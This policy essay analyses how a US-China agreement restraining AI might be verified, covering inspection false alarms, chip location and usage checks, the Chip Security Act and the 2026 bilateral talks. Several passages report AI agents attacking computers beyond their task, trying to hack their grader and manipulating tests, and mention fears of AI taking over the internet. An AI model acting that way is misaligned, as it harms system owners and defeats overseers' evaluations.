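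Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism concerns military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in the software. A 30-megawatt data centre is much easier to recognise than a program, so inspectors could find and count large groups of chips somewhat as they did missiles. But they would need closer access to learn whether the chips were training a forbidden model or serving a bank, and Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse that kind of access.

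### Sixty false alarms a year

A system sensitive enough to catch cheating will sometimes flag innocent work. If an agreement covers 500 sites, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any month, there would be about 60 false alarms a year (500 × 12 × 0.01). The chance of a month without one is below 1 per cent.

If there is also one real violation a year, and the system has an 80 per cent chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 76 would be real. A 1 per cent error rate would give the president's opponents 60 opportunities a year to announce that the rival had been caught, even though engineers might be pleased with it. Accusations over a single Soviet radar went on for years, though in that case the accusers were right.

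Resolving the alarms in private would also add to sceptics' distrust. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, publishes their complaint that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Someone who believes that would see 60 privately resolved alarms as violations that Washington had ignored.

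A second, independent check that cleared 95 per cent of the false alarms and confirmed 90 per cent of the real ones would cut false accusations from 60 a year to three, but it would also lower the chance of catching a real violation from 80 to 72 per cent. Many leaders would accept that loss of assurance for so much more political cover. But the second check might be an urgent visit or a look at the operator's code, so the host would have to reveal more.

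### Access that reassures also exposes

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this need for access is the main obstacle to arms control. A government can remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors in, they write, so that fear alone cannot explain why arms control is rare. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

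Iraq, for example, had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003.

Their model has two conditions. The host must not reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. And monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which in simplified form requires:

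Chance of exposure × value of the deal ≥ chance that cheating succeeds × gain from success − cost of trying

Suppose cheating has a 0.2 chance of success, a gain of 40 and a cost of 2, while the deal is worth 10 to the potential cheat. The expected net gain from cheating is 6, so if exposure would end the deal, its probability must be at least 0.6 to deter cheating. Successful cheating soon becomes obvious, so the chance of exposure is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the detection rate for unsuccessful attempts. Monitors must therefore detect at least 50 per cent of those attempts. If the host can safely allow enough access for them to detect 60 per cent, the two sides can make a deal.

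This result assumes that arming earns no money, but a forbidden AI model might earn enough to cover its cost. If the cost of trying falls to zero, monitors must detect 75 per cent of attempts, and no level of access satisfies both sides. Raising the gain from 40 to 50 has the same effect.

Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off also makes arms control so difficult at home, because each government refuses the monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. This explanation fits the 1963 test ban talks fairly well, but the Senate's 1999 vote less well, since inspections were not the only objection.

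Inspectors at a data centre would be working close to secrets. Daley points out that while checking a training run, they might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do national security work and how a leading company trains its models.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley's central claim, published in August 2026, is that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance. Opponents on that side use the uncertainty to demand more proof, which requires more access. AI could speed this up, because better software can extract secrets from apparently harmless records, including ones inspectors collected years earlier. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

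Daley argues from past cases and has not measured the effect. The dispute over the number of inspections in the test ban talks supports the argument. But the INF talks show that the terms of a deal can also change how much proof it needs, because a total ban on the missiles needed less proof than a partial one. For AI, requiring slow connections between groups of chips might also reduce the proof needed, because inspectors could check the equipment without judging every computing job.

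Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing each check to reveal compliance and as little else as possible, and letting the host see what inspectors collected. The idea builds on "demonstrable control over information" from *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a hostile state. Filterability also cannot stop an intelligence agency from combining an inspector's report with information from elsewhere.

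Even if filterability worked technically, it could weaken the president's case at home. The neutral data centre might report only that a training run had passed. That would protect the host's secrets, but a suspicious senator could judge the result only by the reputation of the people who built the centre.

Daley also wants independent experts to test critics' claims about cheating under conditions that everyone has agreed on in advance. They would publish their conclusions and margins of error but keep sensitive methods secret. This could help a great deal with false alarms, because sixty a year would cause less outrage if senators had heard that figure before they voted. But with the methods secret, the public would again have to trust the people who interpreted the evidence.

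Another proposal is for the two countries' experts to test monitoring methods together before their governments adopt firm positions. The seismologists' joint work on the test ban took two decades and did not settle the argument in the Senate. Daley expects AI testing to move in much shorter cycles, which would leave experts less time to build trust.

Under the last remedy, checks would continue during training, inspectors could quickly challenge suspicious activity, and penalties would start with measures such as extra inspections. Unlike snapback in the Iran deal, such penalties would suit a minor breach. Speed matters because a finished model is easy to copy. Daley says a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after training has finished.

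Daley expects these measures to slow the loop but not end it. The agreed tests seem most useful to a leader because they would make it harder for critics to invent a new standard after the treaty was signed.

### When the limit stops measuring the danger

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors cite a historical trend in which the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 30,000 chips for 96 days now would need 10,000 chips for the same period a year later and about 3,300 the year after. Ten thousand chips is near the smallest number the satellite test could reliably find.

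Governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to monitor more sites. If the number rose from 500 to 5,000, the same error rate would produce 600 false alarms a year. Each change would also reopen the argument about whether verification was adequate.

The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. The proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, and it would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check what they were doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help. A president would probably find it harder to defend monitoring American scientists than inspecting Chinese buildings.

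A country could gain new capabilities from a model it already has, without a new training run, because reasoning models can solve harder problems when they use more computation on each answer. The rival might therefore move ahead while inspectors correctly reported that nobody had broken the training limit. Sceptics would then tell the leader that the agreement allowed too much, an objection that also hurt the Iran deal.

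A more basic difficulty is that one country might gain a decisive lead. Daley's case for monitoring assumes that both countries would rather have warning of each other's progress than risk a surprise. That is plausible while neither expects a small lead to last. But a government that believes its lead could become permanent has little reason to show its rival how close it is to that point. The country behind might welcome monitoring because it fears the same outcome.

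Governments sometimes take risks on a rival they expect to cheat. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that a change of leadership or social unrest can lead them to try an agreement with intensive verification. But a president who accepted limits while ahead in AI would have to persuade voters that the monitors could detect cheating before the country lost its lead. That promise would be easier to make before either country thought it was about to win.

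## Chips that report their location or use: enforcement tool or mutual assurance

Monthly inspections leave gaps, and each visit needs the host's consent. Chip-based verification would collect some of the same evidence continuously, using hardware or firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) in or next to AI chips. A location check estimates where a chip is, and a usage check produces evidence of what it has computed.

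An agreement to restrain AI would depend mainly on checks on how chips are used, which are still experimental. Location checks are simpler, and American law may soon require them. But Congress wants them in order to stop companies from smuggling chips into China, which makes it harder to offer China the same technology as mutual assurance.

### Where a chip is

Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most leading AI models, builds a cryptographic key into its recent processors, so that each can prove its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a location check would use that key:

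1. A server at a known location sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs the message with its key and returns it, so the server knows which chip answered.
3. The server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a request. The signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. It is not in Shenzhen, where market vendors have openly sold restricted Nvidia chips, because Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away and a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

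A smuggler can slow a reply down but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby. A slow one proves little, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network might also take 25 milliseconds. Near a border the servers have to be much closer. To show that a chip is within 50 km, a server must get a reply within half a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Satellite navigation is more precise in the open, but its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

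Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers, each costing about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

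A location check does not show who is using a chip or for what. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complains that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips could pass a location check, and so could a chip training a forbidden model at a declared site.

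### What a chip has done

One kind of usage check relies on a signed record that the chip keeps of its own work. The signature shows that nobody has altered the record since the chip signed it, but not that the record was true. If the maker had hidden a way to switch the recording off, the signature would still look valid.

Recomputation, where inspectors re-run a sample of the declared work, requires less trust in the chipmaker, because a matching result is still evidence even if the maker may have hidden something in the chips. Inspectors still have to trust the device that copied the data entering and leaving the chips. They also have to allow for small differences in results, because chips can round numbers in different orders, and a cheat could try to hide within that margin.

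Two firms described their pilot systems in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, lists claims that a usage check might support, such as that a group of chips is only running finished models, or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo is building a recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Devices called network taps copy the traffic, and a technique called DiFR compares the recorded output with that of a fresh run. The firm is also working on power measurements and on wiping chips' memory, which could help expose undeclared work.

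Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed where a government-funded red team tries to defeat verification devices on racks of H100 servers. The team controls the technical side of the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. These descriptions come from the makers and include no detection rates. Tests on a few racks also cannot show how the equipment would perform at a site with 30,000 chips.

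| | Location check | Signed usage record | Recomputed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The chip is within some distance of a server | Nobody has changed the chip's record | Declared work gives the declared result |
| To whom | Whoever runs the servers | Anyone who can check the signature | Whoever controls the second computer |
| Maturity | Nvidia is deploying a version | Experimental | Pilot on one rack |
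| Who must trust the chip's maker | Everyone who relies on the keys | Everyone who relies on the record | Mainly those who cannot inspect the taps or the second computer, if the same firm makes them |

### The Chip Security Act

In spring 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who had designed computer chips, told Reuters he wanted rules to track exported chips and to prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence. The draft that followed avoided mandatory "kill switches" and put off more intrusive mechanisms until after a study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

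Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version on 15 May with Foster and six others, making four sponsors from each party. Under the original text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the commerce secretary would have to require location verification on covered chips within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

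The sponsors presented the bill as a way to stop smuggling. Huizenga said it would help keep advanced chips from "nefarious actors" (Reuters, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race," and his colleague John Moolenaar praised the bill for "denying our adversaries access to computing power" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

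Outside Congress, the bill won support from groups that usually distrust arms control. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish lobbying group, endorsed it as part of a "global AI arms race" with the Chinese Communist Party. The Heritage Foundation had doubted verification during the Cold War, but it published *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), which called the bill "a practical solution". These endorsers wanted to know where American chips went, and did not propose that China should learn anything about chips in the United States.

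By July 2026 senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with two others that would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, agreed on 3 December. As of 4 December, Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, supported all three measures and said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

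As drafted, the Act would accept site inspections or statements from companies instead of signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An exporter might therefore comply without using chip-based verification.

### Nvidia's changing position

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The Financial Times then found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Nvidia worried that overseas customers would stop trusting chips with tracking features and buy elsewhere. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which Nvidia belongs to, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

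The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigned for the bill, quoted Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop". It also pointed out that the trade groups' position was circular, because they wanted companies to validate the technology at a global scale before anyone required them to deploy it. In November 2026 Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

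In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in, but it would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. By November 2026 spying allegations had made new chip laws more likely, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia now said the requirement would help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

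Fleet Intelligence combines server operating data with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI counted. Nvidia gave no start date for the new tracking requirement. Three days after the announcement, Huang told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

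Senators could reasonably welcome the change and still be wary of the company's technical advice. Nvidia knows better than anyone what its chips can do, but it earns money by selling them, and its public statements about tracking had changed with the political pressure.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, but gave no technical evidence of a backdoor.

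Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and that both were bad ideas. Transformer noted that delay-based location checks need neither, and that the Chip Security Act did not call for them. But Foster had proposed chips that would not start without a licence, so the regulator's concern about American interest in remote control had a basis. A buyer also cannot easily distinguish firmware that only reports a location from firmware that can do more.

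China also had commercial reasons to complain, since it wanted its own chipmakers to grow. In the weeks after the summons, officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. But in January 2026, after President Trump had agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200, Beijing let three large technology companies buy it. The Washington Examiner cites a Reuters report that Beijing was balancing its need for AI chips against its support for domestic ones. Beijing is unlikely to have made that exception if it was convinced that Nvidia's chips were dangerous. Its security concern may have been genuine, but it was apparently willing to accept some risk to get better chips.

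Beijing continued to oppose the American bills. In July 2026, after news that the Chip Security Act might be added to the defence bill, the Chinese embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and accused Washington of "weaponising" trade (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and was telling investors to expect no revenue there, although it still earned $2.4 billion in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

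### Watching American chips too

Hawks can support the Chip Security Act because it restricts China but not the United States, and China can refuse tracking for the same reason. An American leader could then cite the refusal as evidence of bad faith, much as opponents of arms control could in the 1980s when Moscow rejected inspections.

A mutual system would have to give China evidence about chips in American data centres, including some used for military or intelligence work. Few of the Act's supporters have reason to want that. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testified for the AI company Anthropic that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. If the controls exist to keep China behind, Beijing will see a tracking device as part of that effort.

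Democrats have taken much the same position. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats publicly pressed Trump on AI export controls when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026. Any president who proposed mutual tracking would probably face critics in both parties.

Mutual tracking would also have to include Chinese-made chips, which do not contain Nvidia's keys. Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and were made in roughly a hundred times the quantity. On those figures, Chinese chips supplied about one four-hundredth as much new computing power, so excluding them would have made little difference at first. But Transformer reported that China hoped to triple its production in 2026, and strictly enforced tracking could encourage Chinese companies to switch to domestic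 chips, reducing the share of China's computing power that American location checks cover.

As a compromise, China could accept tracked chips in exchange for being allowed to buy better ones. Shipments would stop if the chips were moved or if usage checks found forbidden training. The H200 purchases suggest that Beijing might consider such a trade. Hawks in Washington would dislike it, and one of the bills attached to the defence package would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The compromise would also leave chips in the United States unmonitored.

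### Hardware that both sides can examine

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with radiation detectors. A detector that measures a warhead too well can reveal its design, while one built by the host may give a false result. Britain and Norway jointly designed a detector that would show only whether an object passed the test. In such projects, the host often supplies many identical devices, and the inspectors randomly choose some to use and others to take apart.

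If a host supplied 20 devices and had tampered with ten of them, inspectors who took apart five at random would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. If the host had tampered with only two, the chance would be 45 per cent. Both figures assume that the inspectors would recognise tampering. That is a large assumption for an AI chip, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors, too many for anyone to rule out a hidden function by taking the chip apart.

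Putting the trusted equipment beside the chip instead of inside it makes sense because a network tap has a much simpler job than an AI processor, so two governments could more plausibly design one together and inspect samples. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues proposed would apply the same principle to the computer that re-runs the work. In 2025 the security specialist James Petrie and colleagues proposed sealing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor to monitor it. The design would be public, so a rival could study it, but someone would still have to confirm that the factory had followed it.

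Amodo's model for this work is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An AI version could begin with a few racks in each country and let each side's engineers try to cheat the other's equipment. Neither government would have to reveal where its most important chips were.

### A senator and a sealed chip

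A legislator could sensibly support tracking chips for export enforcement and reject the same technology as a basis for restraint under an agreement with China, so the 42–0 committee vote doesn't show that legislators already trust chips to check themselves. If a location check misses a smuggled chip, the United States is roughly where it was before, with some of its chips in China. Under an agreement, a missed violation could let China move ahead while American companies held back.

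Even if the chip does the checking, that legislator would still have to trust the maker, whoever guards the keys and whoever runs the servers. A leader could not accurately say that the chip removes the need for trust. Scott had asked at the December hearing whether American companies could "be entrusted with America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight". He was talking about Nvidia, and a device built partly in China would hardly reassure him more.

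Engineers could demonstrate a location check to a Senate committee by moving a server from Virginia to California and showing that its replies to a computer in Virginia now take at least 35 milliseconds over fibre. A usage check has no equally simple demonstration, so senators would depend on people who could examine the design and vouch for it. Foster might do this in the House, as John Glenn could have done for SALT II, but his support for tracking exports does not mean he would support letting China monitor American chips.

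Lucid's red team may give leaders better evidence to cite. A leader could say that hostile experts had tried 200 ways to fool the system and succeeded with six (both numbers are invented), and other experts could test that claim. Opponents would quote the six, and Chinese officials might not trust a red team that another government paid for. But the leader could explain how inspectors and intelligence agencies would cover those weaknesses. Amodo itself recommends combining its tools with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Anyone who had promised that the chips made trust unnecessary would struggle to explain even one successful attack.

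## The US-China talks of 2026: who asks for verification and why

The United States and China have not agreed on any limit that such equipment could check, so no president has had to defend it before the Senate. The two governments did begin talks about AI in 2026, and American executives, senators and researchers said what a deal should contain. Many of them asked for verification, though they meant different things by it, while the negotiators hardly mentioned it.

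### From an open letter to Shenzhen

News that Washington and Beijing planned to discuss AI came out on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In the letter, they asked the US government to build the capacity to do this through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories and summarises their case in three claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger.

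In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, a group of AI agents had attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. The leaders of OpenAI and xAI also called for a slower pace.

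Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On 23 September, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues urged President Trump to negotiate an agreement with Xi on the most advanced AI. The next day, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had already held a first AI dialogue during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

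*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments did promise to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" because Trump dislikes the term AI.

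In October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not say when the dialogue would meet or who would attend, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due in November.

### What the two governments agreed

The talks have produced three commitments, and neither government has announced a way to verify any of them.

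| Commitment | What would break it | How the other side might find out |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Hiding a serious incident | Its own intelligence, a leak or visible damage |
| A regular AI dialogue | Refusing to meet | At once |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Letting AI launch a major operation alone | Probably only from a defector or captured records |

The incident channel depends on each government reporting its own failures. Public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government might use the channel to keep the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it has less reason to report an incident it thinks it can hide.

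Silence on the channel is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose the chance of a serious incident in China in a given year is 20 per cent, and Beijing would report half of such incidents (both numbers are invented). After a year without an alert, Washington should still put the chance that a serious incident occurred at about 11 per cent.

The US and China made the military commitment in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says more generally that AI must always remain under human control. The commitment extends the one Biden and Xi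 made in 2024 about nuclear weapons, and should be just as easy to defend. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition".

### Amodei's evaluators

Amodei's September essay deals mostly with verification inside companies. It proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its models.
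2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

Amodei calls the embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

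An evaluator at Anthropic could tell the American government whether the company was keeping a promise. This would help Chinese officials much less, since they would have to trust an American evaluator's report on an American company. They could ask for evaluators of their own, but giving them employee-like access would go far beyond what arms inspectors have had, even at Votkinsk.

Amodei does not use China as a reason for American companies to wait. Two of the three steps could go ahead without Beijing, so the demand for verification does not postpone them. How long it would delay an agreement with China depends on how much evidence would be enough. Chip registries could be ready within a year, but the fuller system that Harack and colleagues describe would take about five. If Amodei is right about the next six to 12 months, waiting for the fuller system would mean no agreement during the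 period that worries him most.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Verification that included China would address only the first of these reasons. Amodei adds, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

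### What the senators and the employees asked for

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reproduces part of the senators' letter. The senators asked the two presidents to discuss standards for developing and testing AI, "oversight and monitoring of models", human control of autonomous systems, and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". They wanted verification so that both countries could be sure an agreement was being enforced.

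In their letter, the 17 senators supported the dialogue and said that diplomacy could not wait, without making verification a condition for starting talks. They did not specify which technology they had in mind or how much uncertainty they would accept, which leaves them free to support a modest deal or reject almost any deal as badly verified. Either way, they had good reason to mention verification. Other Senate Democrats were pressing Trump the same week to keep advanced chips from China, and demanding verification let the 17 favour an agreement without seeming to trust Beijing.

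The employees' letter avoids this difficulty by asking for the means to slow down before anyone decides to use them. IFP similarly recommends that American and Chinese officials use the talks to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability. A president could easily defend this preparation because it limits nothing. But a government that wanted to avoid restraint could keep preparing for years. Deadlines for testing the equipment and deciding whether it was good enough would make that harder.

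### Trump and the Republicans

Trump has not asked for verification because he has not proposed any restraint that needs it. After the September summit, he was reluctant to add new guardrails and said he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI regulation while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

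Trump's public assurance about China rested on his personal relationship with Xi. "As long as you and I are in charge," he told Xi, "we are never going to have a problem." *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also describes a hug at the airport. Reagan got on well with Gorbachev too, but he told Americans that the INF Treaty did not depend on their relationship.

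Bessent defended the talks more fully in a speech on 10 November. He said the countries should have no illusions about their differences, and that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After Shenzhen he added that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions three days before the two presidents met. Bessent's political cover comes from American strength, as Kennedy's partly did in 1963. It works because the talks have not required American companies to give anything up.

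David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected to Amodei's November plan for legislation on other grounds. According to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), he called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help established companies keep out competitors. Better inspections in China could not resolve that objection, because it concerns who profits from the rules in America.

The Republicans best known for distrusting China have put their effort into the Chip Security Act, which sets no matching limit on the United States. If they demanded strict verification of an AI agreement, one test of their purpose would be whether they accepted limits on the United States once China had accepted inspectors. They backed the Act as a way to win the race with China, which suggests they would not accept such limits.

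### Agreeing when to brake

Shlomit Wagman once led the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, advises the two governments not to negotiate how fast AI should advance. They should agree on warning signs in advance, and slow or pause specified work when those signs appear. Possible signs include:

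- AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research by itself
- models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual growth in the use of computing power
- methods of development that leave people less able to see what AI systems are doing

This would be easier to defend than an immediate slowdown. The leader gives up nothing at signing and, when the time comes to slow down, can point to a danger that both governments had already described. Wagman also accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that keeping the agreement is the better choice. This standard does not require the certainty that opponents of the test ban demanded.

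But the agreement would need two checks, one to show whether a warning sign had appeared and another to show whether the work had then slowed down. Outsiders could observe only one of the five signs, the growth in computing power, with much confidence, because the evidence for the others is mostly inside the companies. If monitors had a 70 per cent chance of noticing a hidden warning sign and a 60 per cent chance of noticing that a country had secretly failed to slow down (again, invented numbers), both checks would work only 42 per cent of the time.

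Negotiators would also have to set a numerical threshold for each sign. The choice is urgent because, by Amodei's account, AI was already speeding up AI research in the summer of 2026 and agents had tried to hack their grader. Low thresholds would therefore bring an immediate slowdown, which Trump does not want. High thresholds could delay restraint until the leading country thought it was about to win, when its government would have the strongest motive to dispute the evidence.

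### A verified second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. Inspectors cannot remove this objection, because perfect inspections would confirm that China was staying behind.

The form of the limit affects who objects to it. If China is six months behind and both countries agree to halve their pace, the gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs 12 months to reach the current American level. If they instead agree on a ceiling at that level, the United States stops and China catches up in six months. Beijing therefore has reason to refuse the equal slowdown, and American hawks have reason to refuse the ceiling. Both would be objecting to the terms of the deal, as critics of the Iran agreement did.

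American supporters of an AI agreement make the problem harder by promising to keep the lead. Amodei writes that pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". The senators said that cooperation would protect American "safety and leadership". Such promises help supporters in Washington answer the charge that they are giving something away, but they can also make Chinese officials wary of an agreement. A Chinese critic of Amodei's plan could also cite his company, Anthropic, which has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

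Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back Chinese AI, so that China prefers a deal that binds both countries. In the words of their subtitle, Washington would trade throttling for pacing. Chip controls are the most obvious way to throttle, and offering to relax them would give Beijing something that inspections cannot.

The threat loses force as China learns to make better chips, although Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Xi might also find it harder to accept a deal that looked like surrender to American pressure. And the offer requires Washington to relax controls that both Republicans and Democrats support. Amodei wants coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which would keep pressure on Beijing but give it little reason to agree.

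### Looking for a hawk

Trump, like Nixon, seems well placed to deal with China without looking soft. He escalated a trade war with China in 2025, and most Republican voters in ARI's poll said they would support him in negotiating an AI agreement with Beijing. He could make an informal arrangement without Senate approval, and few Republicans would want to lead a fight against him.

Trump's signature might still be weak evidence that a deal was safe. In the earlier example, the hawk's approval was persuasive because a hawk would sign only 5 per cent of bad deals. Suppose voters think Trump, who likes making deals and calls Xi "my friend", would sign 90 per cent of good deals and 60 per cent of bad ones. If they start out thinking the deal is equally likely to be good or bad, his signature raises their estimate that it is good from 50 to 60 per cent. The dove's signature in the earlier example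 raised it to 56 per cent. If a senator as selective as the original hawk then studies the deal independently and endorses it, the estimate rises to about 95 per cent.

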